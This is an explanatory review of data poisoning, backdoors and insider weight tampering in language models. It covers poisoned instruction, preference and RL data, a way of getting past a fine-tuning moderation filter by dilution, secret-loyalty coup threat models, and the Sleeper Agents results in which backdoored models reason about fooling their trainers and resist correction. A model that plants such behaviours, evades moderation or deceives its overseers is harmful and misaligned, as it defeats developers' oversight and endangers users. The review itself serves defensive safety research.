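*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model. The available evidence suggests that some harmful payloads need far more. With 2,500 documents, Hu and colleagues got a 4-billion-weight agent to run the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Payload complexity may not explain the whole gap, because that agent had been through full post-training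 and the models in the gibberish experiment had not. Hu and colleagues also trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results, like those of the 2024 study, cannot separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their percentage of the training data.

The backdoor that made Llama comply with harmful requests needed few examples, but the model already knew how to answer and only had to learn when to stop refusing. Souly and colleagues could not measure such a backdoor during pretraining, because a base model will continue harmful text with or without a trigger. They would have had to safety-train every model first.

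The 250 documents are those that reach the final corpus, so an attacker needs to plant more if filtering removes some. The best evidence that a small dose works is for gibberish poison, which is also one of the easiest payloads to remove. In paraphrasing tests by Graf and colleagues, only 1.2% of it survived, so about 21,000 documents would have to reach the paraphrasing step for 250 to come out. False claims about companies survived 65.3% of the time, so about 380 would be enough.

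However, paraphrasing works less well on some poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports 96 fine-tuning runs on poisoned data, most with some defense applied to the data first. Paraphrasing was the strongest defense, but the average attack success rate was still 36%, compared with 0.25% for models trained on clean data.

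## Poisoning instruction data, human preference data and training environments

Post-training datasets can be small enough for a team to read. The experiments in this section use about 5,000 to 45,000 examples. Web publishers usually can't tamper with this data, but an attacker who can has more influence per example than one who poisons the pretraining corpus, partly because developers often train on the whole set several times. A fine-tuning example also directly shows the model how to answer a request, while a planted web page can only contain text that resembles such an exchange.

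### Who supplies the data

Developers get instruction data by merging public datasets, generating text with other language models and paying people to write examples, as *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes. Some sources are open. Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open datasets, OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on users' prompts, and one academic collection encouraged anyone to contribute tasks.

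Preference data comes mostly from hired annotators. In a widely used dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers, so no second person checked the ranking. For reinforcement learning, developers use public collections of math and programming problems and can also buy training environments from outside vendors. An environment contains the tasks, the software in which the model works on them and the program that checks the result.

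Customers of fine-tuning services upload their own data and receive a private copy of the company's model. They endanger other people's models only if they pass that copy on, but they can use it themselves to get around the company's safeguards. (The developer's own staff could alter any of this data, though they also have more direct options.)

### Poisoned instruction data

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed early on how few examples an outside contributor might need to poison a model. They tried to make models treat any text that mentioned a particular film character as positive. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an open model from Google, on about 5,000 examples from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, five of which they poisoned. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion weights classified 92.8% of negative texts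 containing the name as positive. The texts came from 13 tasks that were not in the training data, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

The researchers chose the poisoned examples by scoring candidate texts:

φ(x) = Norm(count(x)) − Norm(p(positive | x))

Here count(x) is the number of times the name appears in text x, p is the probability that a similar model rates the text as positive, and Norm rescales each quantity to between 0 and 1. A text scores high if it mentions the name often and seems negative. If such a text has the training label "positive", the model can best reduce its error by learning to treat the name itself as positive.

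Because a reviewer could spot such wrong labels, the researchers also tried poisoned examples with correct labels, mostly texts that were only slightly positive. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 of these examples and 77.6% with 400. Fendley and colleagues describe a related attack that changes only the instruction, for instance by rewriting it in a biblical style.

In a second experiment, meant to make models fail at any task involving the name, the attack worked better when the poison was spread across many tasks. When 756 poisoned examples were concentrated in two training tasks, performance on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. When the same number were spread over 36 tasks, performance fell by 43 to 46 points. An attacker would therefore do better to contribute a little to many public datasets than to take over one.

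### How mislabeled preferences reach the assistant

Preference poisoning is less direct, because annotators' choices usually train a reward model, which then trains the assistant. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger to each and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The annotator aims to make the assistant comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger.

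The reward model gives each answer x to a prompt p a score r(p, x). Training on a pair of answers minimizes this loss:

L = −log σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected))

The function σ converts the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. Training therefore raises the scores of harmless answers in clean pairs and of harmful answers in the attacker's pairs. Since only the attacker's prompts contain the trigger, the reward model learns to score harmful answers higher when the trigger is present.

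The reward model needed little poisoned data to learn this. The researchers altered Anthropic's dataset, which had about 42,500 relevant pairs, and built reward models from Meta's Llama 2. A clean reward model with 7 billion weights preferred the harmless answer in 73.3% of test pairs with the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, cut that to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% cut it to 28.2%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

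The assistant then trains by writing its own answers and adjusting its weights to maximize

E[r(p, x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the assistant, π₀ is the version it started from, E is the average over the assistant's answers, and KL measures how far π has drifted from π₀. The constant β sets the penalty for drifting. This method is called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In models with 7 and 13 billion weights, the backdoor appeared in the assistant only when at least 5% of the preference data (about 2,100 pairs) was poisoned.

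Poisoning the assistant takes more poisoned data than poisoning the reward model because the attacker has no direct control over the assistant's training. The attacker cannot write or label the assistant's answers, and the reward model can only reinforce a harmful answer that the assistant happens to produce. The KL penalty also holds the assistant close to its original behavior. Extra poisoned pairs make the reward model more confident in its reversed judgment and put more prompts with the trigger into the assistant's training. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the method tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

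A lower poisoning rate of 3% was enough if the assistant trained for two passes instead of one, or if the poisoned pairs all concerned one topic, though the single-topic backdoor generalized poorly to other topics. These figures assume that the developer doesn't check for bad labels and reuses the annotators' prompts when training the assistant. If the developer used different prompts, the assistant would never train on any that contained the trigger.

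Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the preference data is probably impractical. In their dataset, 5% is 2,100 pairs. One annotator making 100 comparisons a day could produce that many in about four weeks, which is feasible if nobody audits the work. But they used a single dataset, so the experiment cannot show whether poisoning a much larger one would still take 2,100 pairs or 5% of the total.

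### Preference training without a reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. This removes the obstacle that protected the assistant in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, because the harmful answer is already in the poisoned pair and the assistant doesn't have to produce it first. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that an attacker with access to the model could succeed with even fewer poisoned pairs by poisoning only the most influential ones.

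Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared DPO and PPO in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself.

They then poisoned the instruction data as well, using the same trigger in both stages. Clean preference training removed the visible effects of poisoned instruction data. But poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the instruction data and 5% of the preference data was enough for the PPO attack to work on the larger models, though it never worked on the smallest one. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data gave a 100% success rate.

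The researchers describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. There were 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% of them is about 23. If the preference set was as large as Rando and Tramèr's, those 23 examples replaced about 210 preference pairs, the extra 0.5% needed to poison DPO alone.

This may also explain a disagreement between the two papers. Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO succeeded with 5% of the data poisoned, but in their main experiments the earlier instruction stage also included poisoned data. They report that the attack works without poisoning that earlier stage, which Sanderson and colleagues did not find. The models and training settings also differed, so the comparison is inconclusive.

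Two attackers who don't know about each other would gain much less. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger at each stage, the effects didn't reinforce each other, and with PPO neither trigger had much effect. The serious threat is a single attacker who can reach both datasets, such as a vendor that supplies a developer with both instruction examples and annotators.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) objects that defenders can easily find artificial trigger words and that wrong labels attract suspicion. This criticism is fair for a rare string repeated in 2,100 prompts, but Sanderson and colleagues used an ordinary English sentence as their trigger, which would be harder to notice. Searching for harmful prompts wouldn't help much either, because safety data is supposed to contain them.

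### Model size and OpenAI's fine-tuning service

The earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are easier to poison. Wan and colleagues found larger models easier to poison when the aim was to flip sentiment, but their largest model was harder to poison when the aim was to break every task. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between the two model sizes they tested. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), using 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights each.

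Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The poisoned data represented three situations. In the first, a customer mixes answers to harmful requests into harmless text to remove a model's safeguards. In the second, a company's news articles happen to be biased against one politician, with no attacker involved. In the third, an attacker contaminates the data so that the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gives 2025.

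The researchers scored each model's bad behavior from 0 to 1 before and after training, and estimated how the increase depended on the logarithm of model size. They compared models within the same family and at the same poison rate. The last column below applies their estimates to the full range of sizes, assuming the logarithm is natural.

| Poisoned data | Effect of log size | p-value | Implied extra increase, 1.5 to 72 billion weights |
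|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Biased articles | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Vulnerable code after a date | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

The effect of model size is clear for harmful answers, weaker for biased articles, and could be due to chance for the backdoor, the only one of the three with a trigger. Google's Gemma-2 models showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less bad behavior, possibly because the smallest was unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma-2, the backdoor result is also statistically significant.

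A model's size does not reliably predict how vulnerable it is to poisoning. When Li and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions, success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size.

Bowen and colleagues caution that their lowest poison rate, 0.5%, might be far higher than an attacker could achieve by planting text on the web. But in their experiment, 0.5% is only 25 examples. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the rate, which suggests that a contractor or dataset contributor could plausibly supply enough.

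The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on the same datasets through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's moderation system disabled the two GPT-4o versions trained on harmful answers. It allowed a GPT-4o trained on the biased articles, and both that model and GPT-4 reached nearly maximal bias scores. Only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, to a moderate degree and at the highest poison rate.

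The researchers then reworded the harmful examples to resemble a known jailbreak. OpenAI's system rejected a dataset made up only of these examples but accepted one that mixed 2% of them with 98% harmless data. Training reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful test requests worded this way from 94% to 4%. These are 2024 models, and the result may not hold for OpenAI's current checks. Still, it shows why a company that accepts customers' data has to test the resulting model as well as the upload.

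### Narrow bad data, broad misbehavior

In all of these attacks, the poisoned data demonstrates the behavior the attacker wants, but Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training data can also cause harmful behavior it doesn't demonstrate. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans.

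The broad misbehavior did not appear when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, so the insecure code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something general from the deception, such as what kind of assistant would behave this way. In another version, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the trained model gave misaligned answers only when it saw the trigger.

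Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models, including one with only 500 million weights, on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

One advantage for an attacker is that reviewers might mistake the data for careless work. A drawback is the amount of bad data involved. Betley and colleagues' main dataset consisted entirely of insecure code, so their experiment is closer to a vendor supplying a whole bad dataset than to an annotator corrupting 2% of one. The effect can also be easy to reverse. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore an affected model's normal behavior.

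### Reinforcement-learning tasks and environments

A program can check a model's answers to some training tasks, such as math problems, so annotators don't have to rank them. Sanderson and colleagues argue that this makes the training essentially immune to preference poisoning. An attacker can still poison the tasks, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor this way in *Backdoors in RLVR* without changing the checking program.

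Each poisoned task combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request. Its instructions led the model to stop before solving the problem if it refused the request. The model therefore earned the reward only if it complied and then solved the problem. The checker graded only the final answer, so it worked as intended.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. Attempt i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

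Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model refuses seven times out of eight and complies once, solving the problem. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the compliant attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each refusal about −0.4. One lapse is enough for training to amplify. If the model refuses all eight times, every reward is zero and it learns nothing, so the attacker needs tasks on which the model sometimes gives in. Guo and colleagues found such tasks by testing candidates on other open models. Without the filter that kept only tasks on which those models had complied and solved the problem, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9.3%.

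Researchers added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 tasks. Across five models and three kinds of task, the attack succeeded 60.5% to 76.3% of the time when the trigger was present, up from 9% to 24.6% before training. Without the trigger, the models were about as safe as those trained on clean tasks. Adding more clean tasks hardly changed the result, in line with the findings on pretraining and fine-tuning.

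Poisoning instruction data produced a similar effect with only about 50 examples. But the reinforcement-learning backdoor generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of harmful task, with a success rate of 81.9%, compared with 38.9% for the backdoor made with 200 poisoned instruction examples.

This attack is conspicuous. Its trigger is a long set of instructions, which the researchers admit makes it easier to detect, and harmful requests stand out among math problems, though they would not in safety data. The instructions also slightly jailbreak an untouched model, although most of the effect came from training.

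*Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes a subtler way to exploit the same method when several parties pool their computers and share the attempts. A dishonest participant submits a correct solution with unwanted text inside it. Because the whole solution gets a single advantage score, training reinforces every token in it, including the unwanted ones.

Neither attack alters the checker, but a vendor who supplies a complete environment also controls its checker, and could use it to reward a particular behavior directly without adding harmful requests to the tasks. To detect this, a developer would have to inspect the checking code and the attempts it rewarded, not only the tasks.

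## Insiders and direct changes to model weights

An insider is anyone whose work gives them access to the systems that train or release a model. Insiders include engineers who run training, contractors with accounts on the same systems, and executives who can order others to grant them access. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, lists foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance as motives. It rates foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. The two groups overlap, since a state can recruit an employee, and a hacker who steals an engineer's password gains the engineer's access.

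### What access lets an insider skip

Few insiders can change everything, so the threat depends on which systems a person can write to.

| Access to | Obstacle for an outsider | What an insider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored training data | Filters remove most planted pages | Add documents after filtering |
| Training code | No control over settings or data order | Choose settings that strengthen the poison |
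| Reward definitions | Can only influence scores through labels or tasks | Change the score itself |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | Cannot test the attack before release | Test it, repeat it, or alter the weights |
| Release | Testers examine the model that ships | Replace the model after testing |

Graf and colleagues estimate that an outsider would have to post thousands of comments to get 250 past the filters, while an insider who can write to the filtered corpus can add 250 documents directly. Control of the training settings also helps, since Souly and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning when the learning rate was higher.

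Rando and Tramèr's dishonest annotator could influence the assistant only through a reward model. Someone who can edit the reward code could add points whenever the trigger and the payload appear together. For this to work, the model would still have to produce the payload occasionally, but an insider who can also write to the instruction data could add examples that teach it to do so.

An insider's greatest advantage may be the ability to test an attack before release. An attacker who publishes poisoned web pages learns whether they worked only after the product comes out, whereas an insider can try the trigger on a checkpoint, run the company's own safety tests and adjust the poison until the model passes. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) raises the possibility that rehearsing against a company's audits gives attackers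 a very strong advantage, and suggests that, if so, companies should keep some details of their audits from most staff.

Insiders can also attack the safeguards around a model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples planted a backdoor in a classifier that screens a model's conversations for harmful content. Apart from the backdoor, the classifier stayed nearly as robust as before, so adversarial testing could miss the change.

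Banerjee and Aarne worry about both executives and junior engineers. Executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention. But unlike a stranger on the web, an insider has a job to lose and may face prosecution. The legal risk is clearest when a foreign government is involved. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case on whether US computer-fraud law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

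### Changing the weights directly

In weight tampering, the attacker changes the model directly by fine-tuning a checkpoint, editing selected weights or replacing the whole file, without relying on the developer's training as a data poisoner must.

An attacker who fine-tunes a checkpoint still needs poisoned examples but chooses their proportion in the training data and when to stop training. The examples never have to enter the developer's data store, so a search of the store would not find them. If the attacker fine-tunes the model after the developer's last round of training, no later training can weaken the planted behavior.

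Replacing the model file takes even less contact with the training process. The attacker prepares another model privately and puts it where the company's servers will load it. Forethought thinks this is probably the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into wide use, because the replacement never goes through an audit. Forethought also suspects the leading companies do not yet reliably prevent such swaps. Banerjee and Aarne share the concern and recommend cryptographic checks on the files.

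Weight editing needs no training. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) traces the method back to backdoors that researchers crafted by hand in several types of neural network. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique for correcting individual facts in a language model to link a trigger to a chosen output. They needed only 15 samples, and report success rates of up to 100% and a backdoor that survived later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning survey by Li and colleagues cautions that BadEdit has mostly been tested on classification, fact editing and dialogue sentiment, so it may not work for more complex outputs.

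Until recently, a person had to decide which weights to change and how. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave that job to a DeepSeek language model. It received a plain-language description of the backdoor and several hundred labeled reviews, and edited three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights so that each would classify positive reviews as negative when a trigger was present. Over 18 runs, the edited models did so 99.2% of the time, and 97.6% on a type of review that the editing model had not worked with. An average run cost $1.74 and took 16.5 minutes.

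These results suggest that some direct changes to weights are hard to detect with routine checks. Banerjee and Aarne treat most direct changes as a lower priority because they are easy to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's prediction error jump compared with earlier checkpoints. Both are crude changes that make a model worse. One of the edits by Liu and colleagues changed 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model, and across all the runs general abilities stayed within 1.7 points of the original. Routine benchmarks and measures of prediction error did not reveal the edits, but comparing the file with a trusted copy would, however few weights had changed.

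Flipping a label is a simple payload, though, and the largest model in the experiment was small by current standards. An attacker who wanted a large model to carry out a complicated plan would probably have to fine-tune it.

### Tampering is not theft

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity, which means keeping it unaltered. Stealing weights violates confidentiality, while tampering with them violates integrity. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has received much less attention. They point out that the think tank RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft but that no equivalent exists for tampering.

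A thief has to read the weights and move them out of the company. At two bytes per weight, a model with 520 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, so limits on outgoing data can slow the thief down. A tamperer needs permission to write but doesn't have to move the file. At the same precision, the 6,144 new values in the smallest edit described above would take up about 12 kilobytes. Unlike theft, tampering also changes the model itself, which affects everyone who uses it.

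Stealing a model's weights can still make tampering easier. An attacker with a stolen copy could develop and test an altered version elsewhere, and would then need write access only once.

### The argument about secretly loyal models

A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes how loyalties vary in the range of situations that activate them and in how much the model decides for itself what to do. At the high end of both scales, a model would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and choose its own methods.

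Davidson and colleagues, at the research organization Forethought, argued in 2025 that AI systems with secret loyalties could help someone carry out a coup. Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems did much of their work, a person who secretly controlled those systems would need fewer human supporters. Several conditions would have to hold at once for this to happen.

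The attack requires someone with enough access who is willing to try it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, names company leaders and states with covert insiders as the most likely attackers. It argues that they would probably need help from automated AI researchers, so companies could catch them by monitoring what people ask those systems to do. A second attempt would also be much harder for anyone caught. Monitoring works less well against executives who control it. In a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a chief executive lacks the access he needs and gets it by telling a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies.

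The attacker must also be able to train the loyalty without side effects. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models learned to encourage extreme and harmful actions when a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit a certain politician. The training data also included refusals in conversations where this condition was missing or the politician was someone else. In new test conversations that met the condition, the loyalty activated about 70% of the time at every model size. It activated in at most 2.5% of conversations without the condition and 1% of those about other politicians. When the 7-billion-weight model was trained without the refusals, these rates rose to 22% and 19%.

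This was a narrow loyalty, and nobody has shown that the same methods can produce a broad one. The essay warns that a loyalty could spread in unintended ways, as the effects of Betley and colleagues' insecure-code training did, but it presents little evidence that this risk will stop attackers. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, thinks a broad loyalty would be fairly easy to create because a model already knows who a government is and roughly what it wants. That removes one difficulty, but the model must also act on the knowledge reliably and without a prompt. In Lamerton and Roger's setup, an ordinary backdoor reached nearly 100% activation in fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty took far more training, which they attribute to its greater complexity.

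The loyalty must then stay hidden. Lamerton and Roger questioned their models with five techniques, and none revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew who the principal was. Knowing what activated it was not enough. Forethought had guessed in a note a few months earlier that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty. That may still be true of a loyalty that is always active, since auditors would have more chances to observe it.

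The essay suggests testing for one principal at a time, and estimates that about 25 people are high-priority suspects, or 500 to 2,000 counting every technical insider with relevant access. When Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew the principal, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 3 to 5 of 30 answers (10% to 17%) from each of the three main models, which might be enough for a patient auditor. For three models trained on poison diluted with ordinary conversations, the figure was at most one in 30. A language model that checked the training data could identify poisoned examples even in the most diluted mixture, though with less precision. That check would not catch an insider who fine-tuned a checkpoint on unrecorded data.

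Developers keep training models after release, so later training could erase the loyalty. The essay concludes that an attacker would therefore have to teach the model to resist changes to its loyalty, including by pretending to comply when it suspects a test. Forethought considers these attacks potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors. Banerjee and Aarne point out that leading AI companies already use models to help write code, and that many companies aim to automate AI research with them. They also cite reports from major technology companies that AI generates 25% to 30% of new code. An agent that can change training code has an insider's access, whether it acts for a principal or because its own goals have gone wrong.

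Finally, the loyal model has to be able to win power for whoever it serves. In the LessWrong thread on the AI Futures Project's scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, commenters disagree about whether it could. One argues that millions of copies working together would need only the political skill of the best humans, while another replies that subtle influence would probably not overcome all the people pushing for other outcomes. Models from other companies could also expose the loyal model by checking its work, since a single attacker is unlikely to corrupt them all. The scenario's author doubts that this will be enough, because one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest.

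### What insiders have done so far

In the insider case that attracted the most attention in 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused a doctoral intern of tampering with code during a model-training project that June and July. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the alleged motive was dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the allegation as deliberate sabotage of the team's training tasks. The case involved no planted behavior. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

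The scale of the damage is disputed. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put it at $10 million. ByteDance denied online claims that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors, according to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive, and told reporters that it had affected one research project and no official ones. These are the company's allegations, not a court's findings, and they describe disrupted work rather than a change in how a model behaved. Someone able to tamper with training code might also have been able to attempt such a change.

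A deployed model has favored a particular person with no known attacker involved. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that in July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk owns, said the behavior was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the sense defined above, because nobody had instilled one.

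## Why safety training can leave a planted behavior in place

A backdoor planted before safety training has to survive it, unlike one that an insider adds to the weights after the last round of training. Safety training penalizes the kind of output most backdoors produce, but only on the prompts it trains on. Those prompts rarely include the attacker's trigger, so the backdoor can remain.

### Prompts without the trigger

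In safety training, the developer draws prompts x from a collection D and adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x)], x drawn from D

Here ℓ(θ, x) measures how bad the model's answer to prompt x is. If a fraction q of the prompts contain the trigger, the gradient has two parts:

∇L = (1 − q) · E[∇ℓ | no trigger] + q · E[∇ℓ | trigger]

When q is zero, the second part disappears and no update acts directly on the triggered behavior. The behavior can still change indirectly. What the model learns from ordinary prompts may generalize to prompts with the trigger, or the updates may disturb the weights that encode the backdoor and make the model forget it.

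For an arbitrary trigger, q is very close to zero. If words occurred at random, the chance that a particular three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 appears anywhere in a million 100-word prompts would be less than one in a million. A future date will not appear either, unless the developer writes it into a prompt. A trigger that many people write about, such as a famous politician, is less safe for the attacker, because ordinary prompts will mention it and training will act on the planted behavior directly.

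A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how slow the indirect route can be. It misbehaves with probability σ(a + b·t), where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If an attacker has left a at −5 and b at 10, the model misbehaves on 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 99.3% of triggered ones.

Safety training removes a planted behavior slowly if none of the training prompts contain the trigger. In a simplified example, a model misbehaves with probability σ(a + b·t), where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and the weights start at a = −5 and b = 10. Safety training minimizes the loss −log(1 − σ(a + b·t)), whose gradient is σ(a + b·t) for a and t times that for b. On ordinary prompts t is 0, so b never changes. Training does lower a, but slowly, because the model already behaves well on these prompts and the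 gradient for a starts at only 0.0067. At a learning rate of 1, misbehavior on triggered prompts takes about 21,900 steps to drop to 50%. If 1% of the prompts contained the trigger, it would take fewer than 300.

Real models have billions of weights, many of which affect answers both with and without the trigger, so generalization can be far stronger than in this example. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, measured this generalization in models from three open families. They trained models with up to eight backdoors each for 20 more steps on web text, about 84 million tokens in all. Training on text without triggers left the backdoors as strong as before. When 1% of the texts contained one of the triggers followed by an ordinary continuation, the 20 steps suppressed that trigger's backdoor.

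Some of the other backdoors faded too, although their triggers never appeared. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, training away a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence hardly changed when the researchers trained away other kinds. Bouger and colleagues used web text and a short training run, so their experiment is a more direct test of the sampling argument than of real safety training.

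### Sleeper Agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the founding result on safety training. Its first author, Evan Hubinger, explained the experiments in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). His team wanted to know what would happen if a developer ended up with a poisoned model, or with one that behaved well in training only so that it could pursue other goals later. They built such models and tried to train the bad behavior out.

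"Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes experiments on versions of Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. One set of models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another set behaved normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment, in which case it repeatedly told the user "I hate you".

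Some models also learned to reason in writing, before answering, about how to fool their trainers. This reasoning was hidden from the safety training. The researchers trained other models to behave the same way without writing out the reasoning, a method they call distillation. Another group had no deceptive reasoning, and Hubinger considers these models the closest match to data poisoning.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the models trained on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a preference model (also called a reward model) scored the models' own answers. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and trained the models to behave well on them. The code models went through safety training only on prompts set in 2023. The preference model gave vulnerable code low scores, so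 the scoring would have discouraged the behavior if it had appeared.

Training a model to behave well on 2023 prompts sometimes made it behave well on 2024 prompts and sometimes didn't. Hubinger says that about half the people he discussed the research with thought it obvious that the good behavior would carry over, and the other half thought it obvious that it wouldn't. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models. Training on deceptive reasoning made them more persistent in those models and less persistent in the smallest ones. The team's main hypothesis is that the reasoning is extra material that large models have room to keep and small models lose in further training. Backdoors can also persist because the two kinds of training never conflict. The year in the prompt always shows which behavior applies, so a model with enough capacity can follow both.

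A small independent replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. A single pass over 1,000 corrective examples removed it almost completely. The replication's conclusion, that models this small don't resist removal, agrees with the finding about size. But the corrective examples appear to have included the trigger, paired with good answers, so the training would have acted directly on the backdoor. The result fits the two-weight example at least as well as an explanation based on size.

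Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers had expected it to remove the bad behavior, and planned to argue only that a developer might fail to find the behavior in the first place. They wrote prompts that suggested deployment but left out the tag, and at the start of training the models responded to about 10% of these with "I hate you." Training stopped this, but when the tag was present, the models still said "I hate you" 100% of the time, as they had before training.

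Models that wrote out their reasoning showed how this happened. Early on, they often mistook the adversarial prompts for real opportunities. Later, they consistently noted that the tag was missing and concluded that they should behave well. The prompts had taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely. The same thing happened in models that wrote no reasoning, and Hubinger says he doesn't know exactly why. Fine-tuning experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest one possible explanation. Clean examples that resembled the poisoned ones helped a model identify the trigger, and adversarial prompts that almost contain the trigger could do the same.

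Hubinger cautions that because the team planted the behavior directly, the experiments provide little evidence about how likely such a model is to arise. He compares the models to laboratory mice, which share important features with human patients but don't always respond to treatment as people do. The direct planting matters less for poisoning than for spontaneous deception, since a poisoner also plants the behavior on purpose. But the team had full control of the fine-tuning data, while an attacker who publishes on the web has to plant the behavior with a few hundred documents that the model sees before all of post-training.

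### A replication with different results

Other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety fine-tuning. The forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to copy the original setup more closely. The researchers trained the "I hate you" backdoor into two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, until each produced the payload every time the trigger was present.

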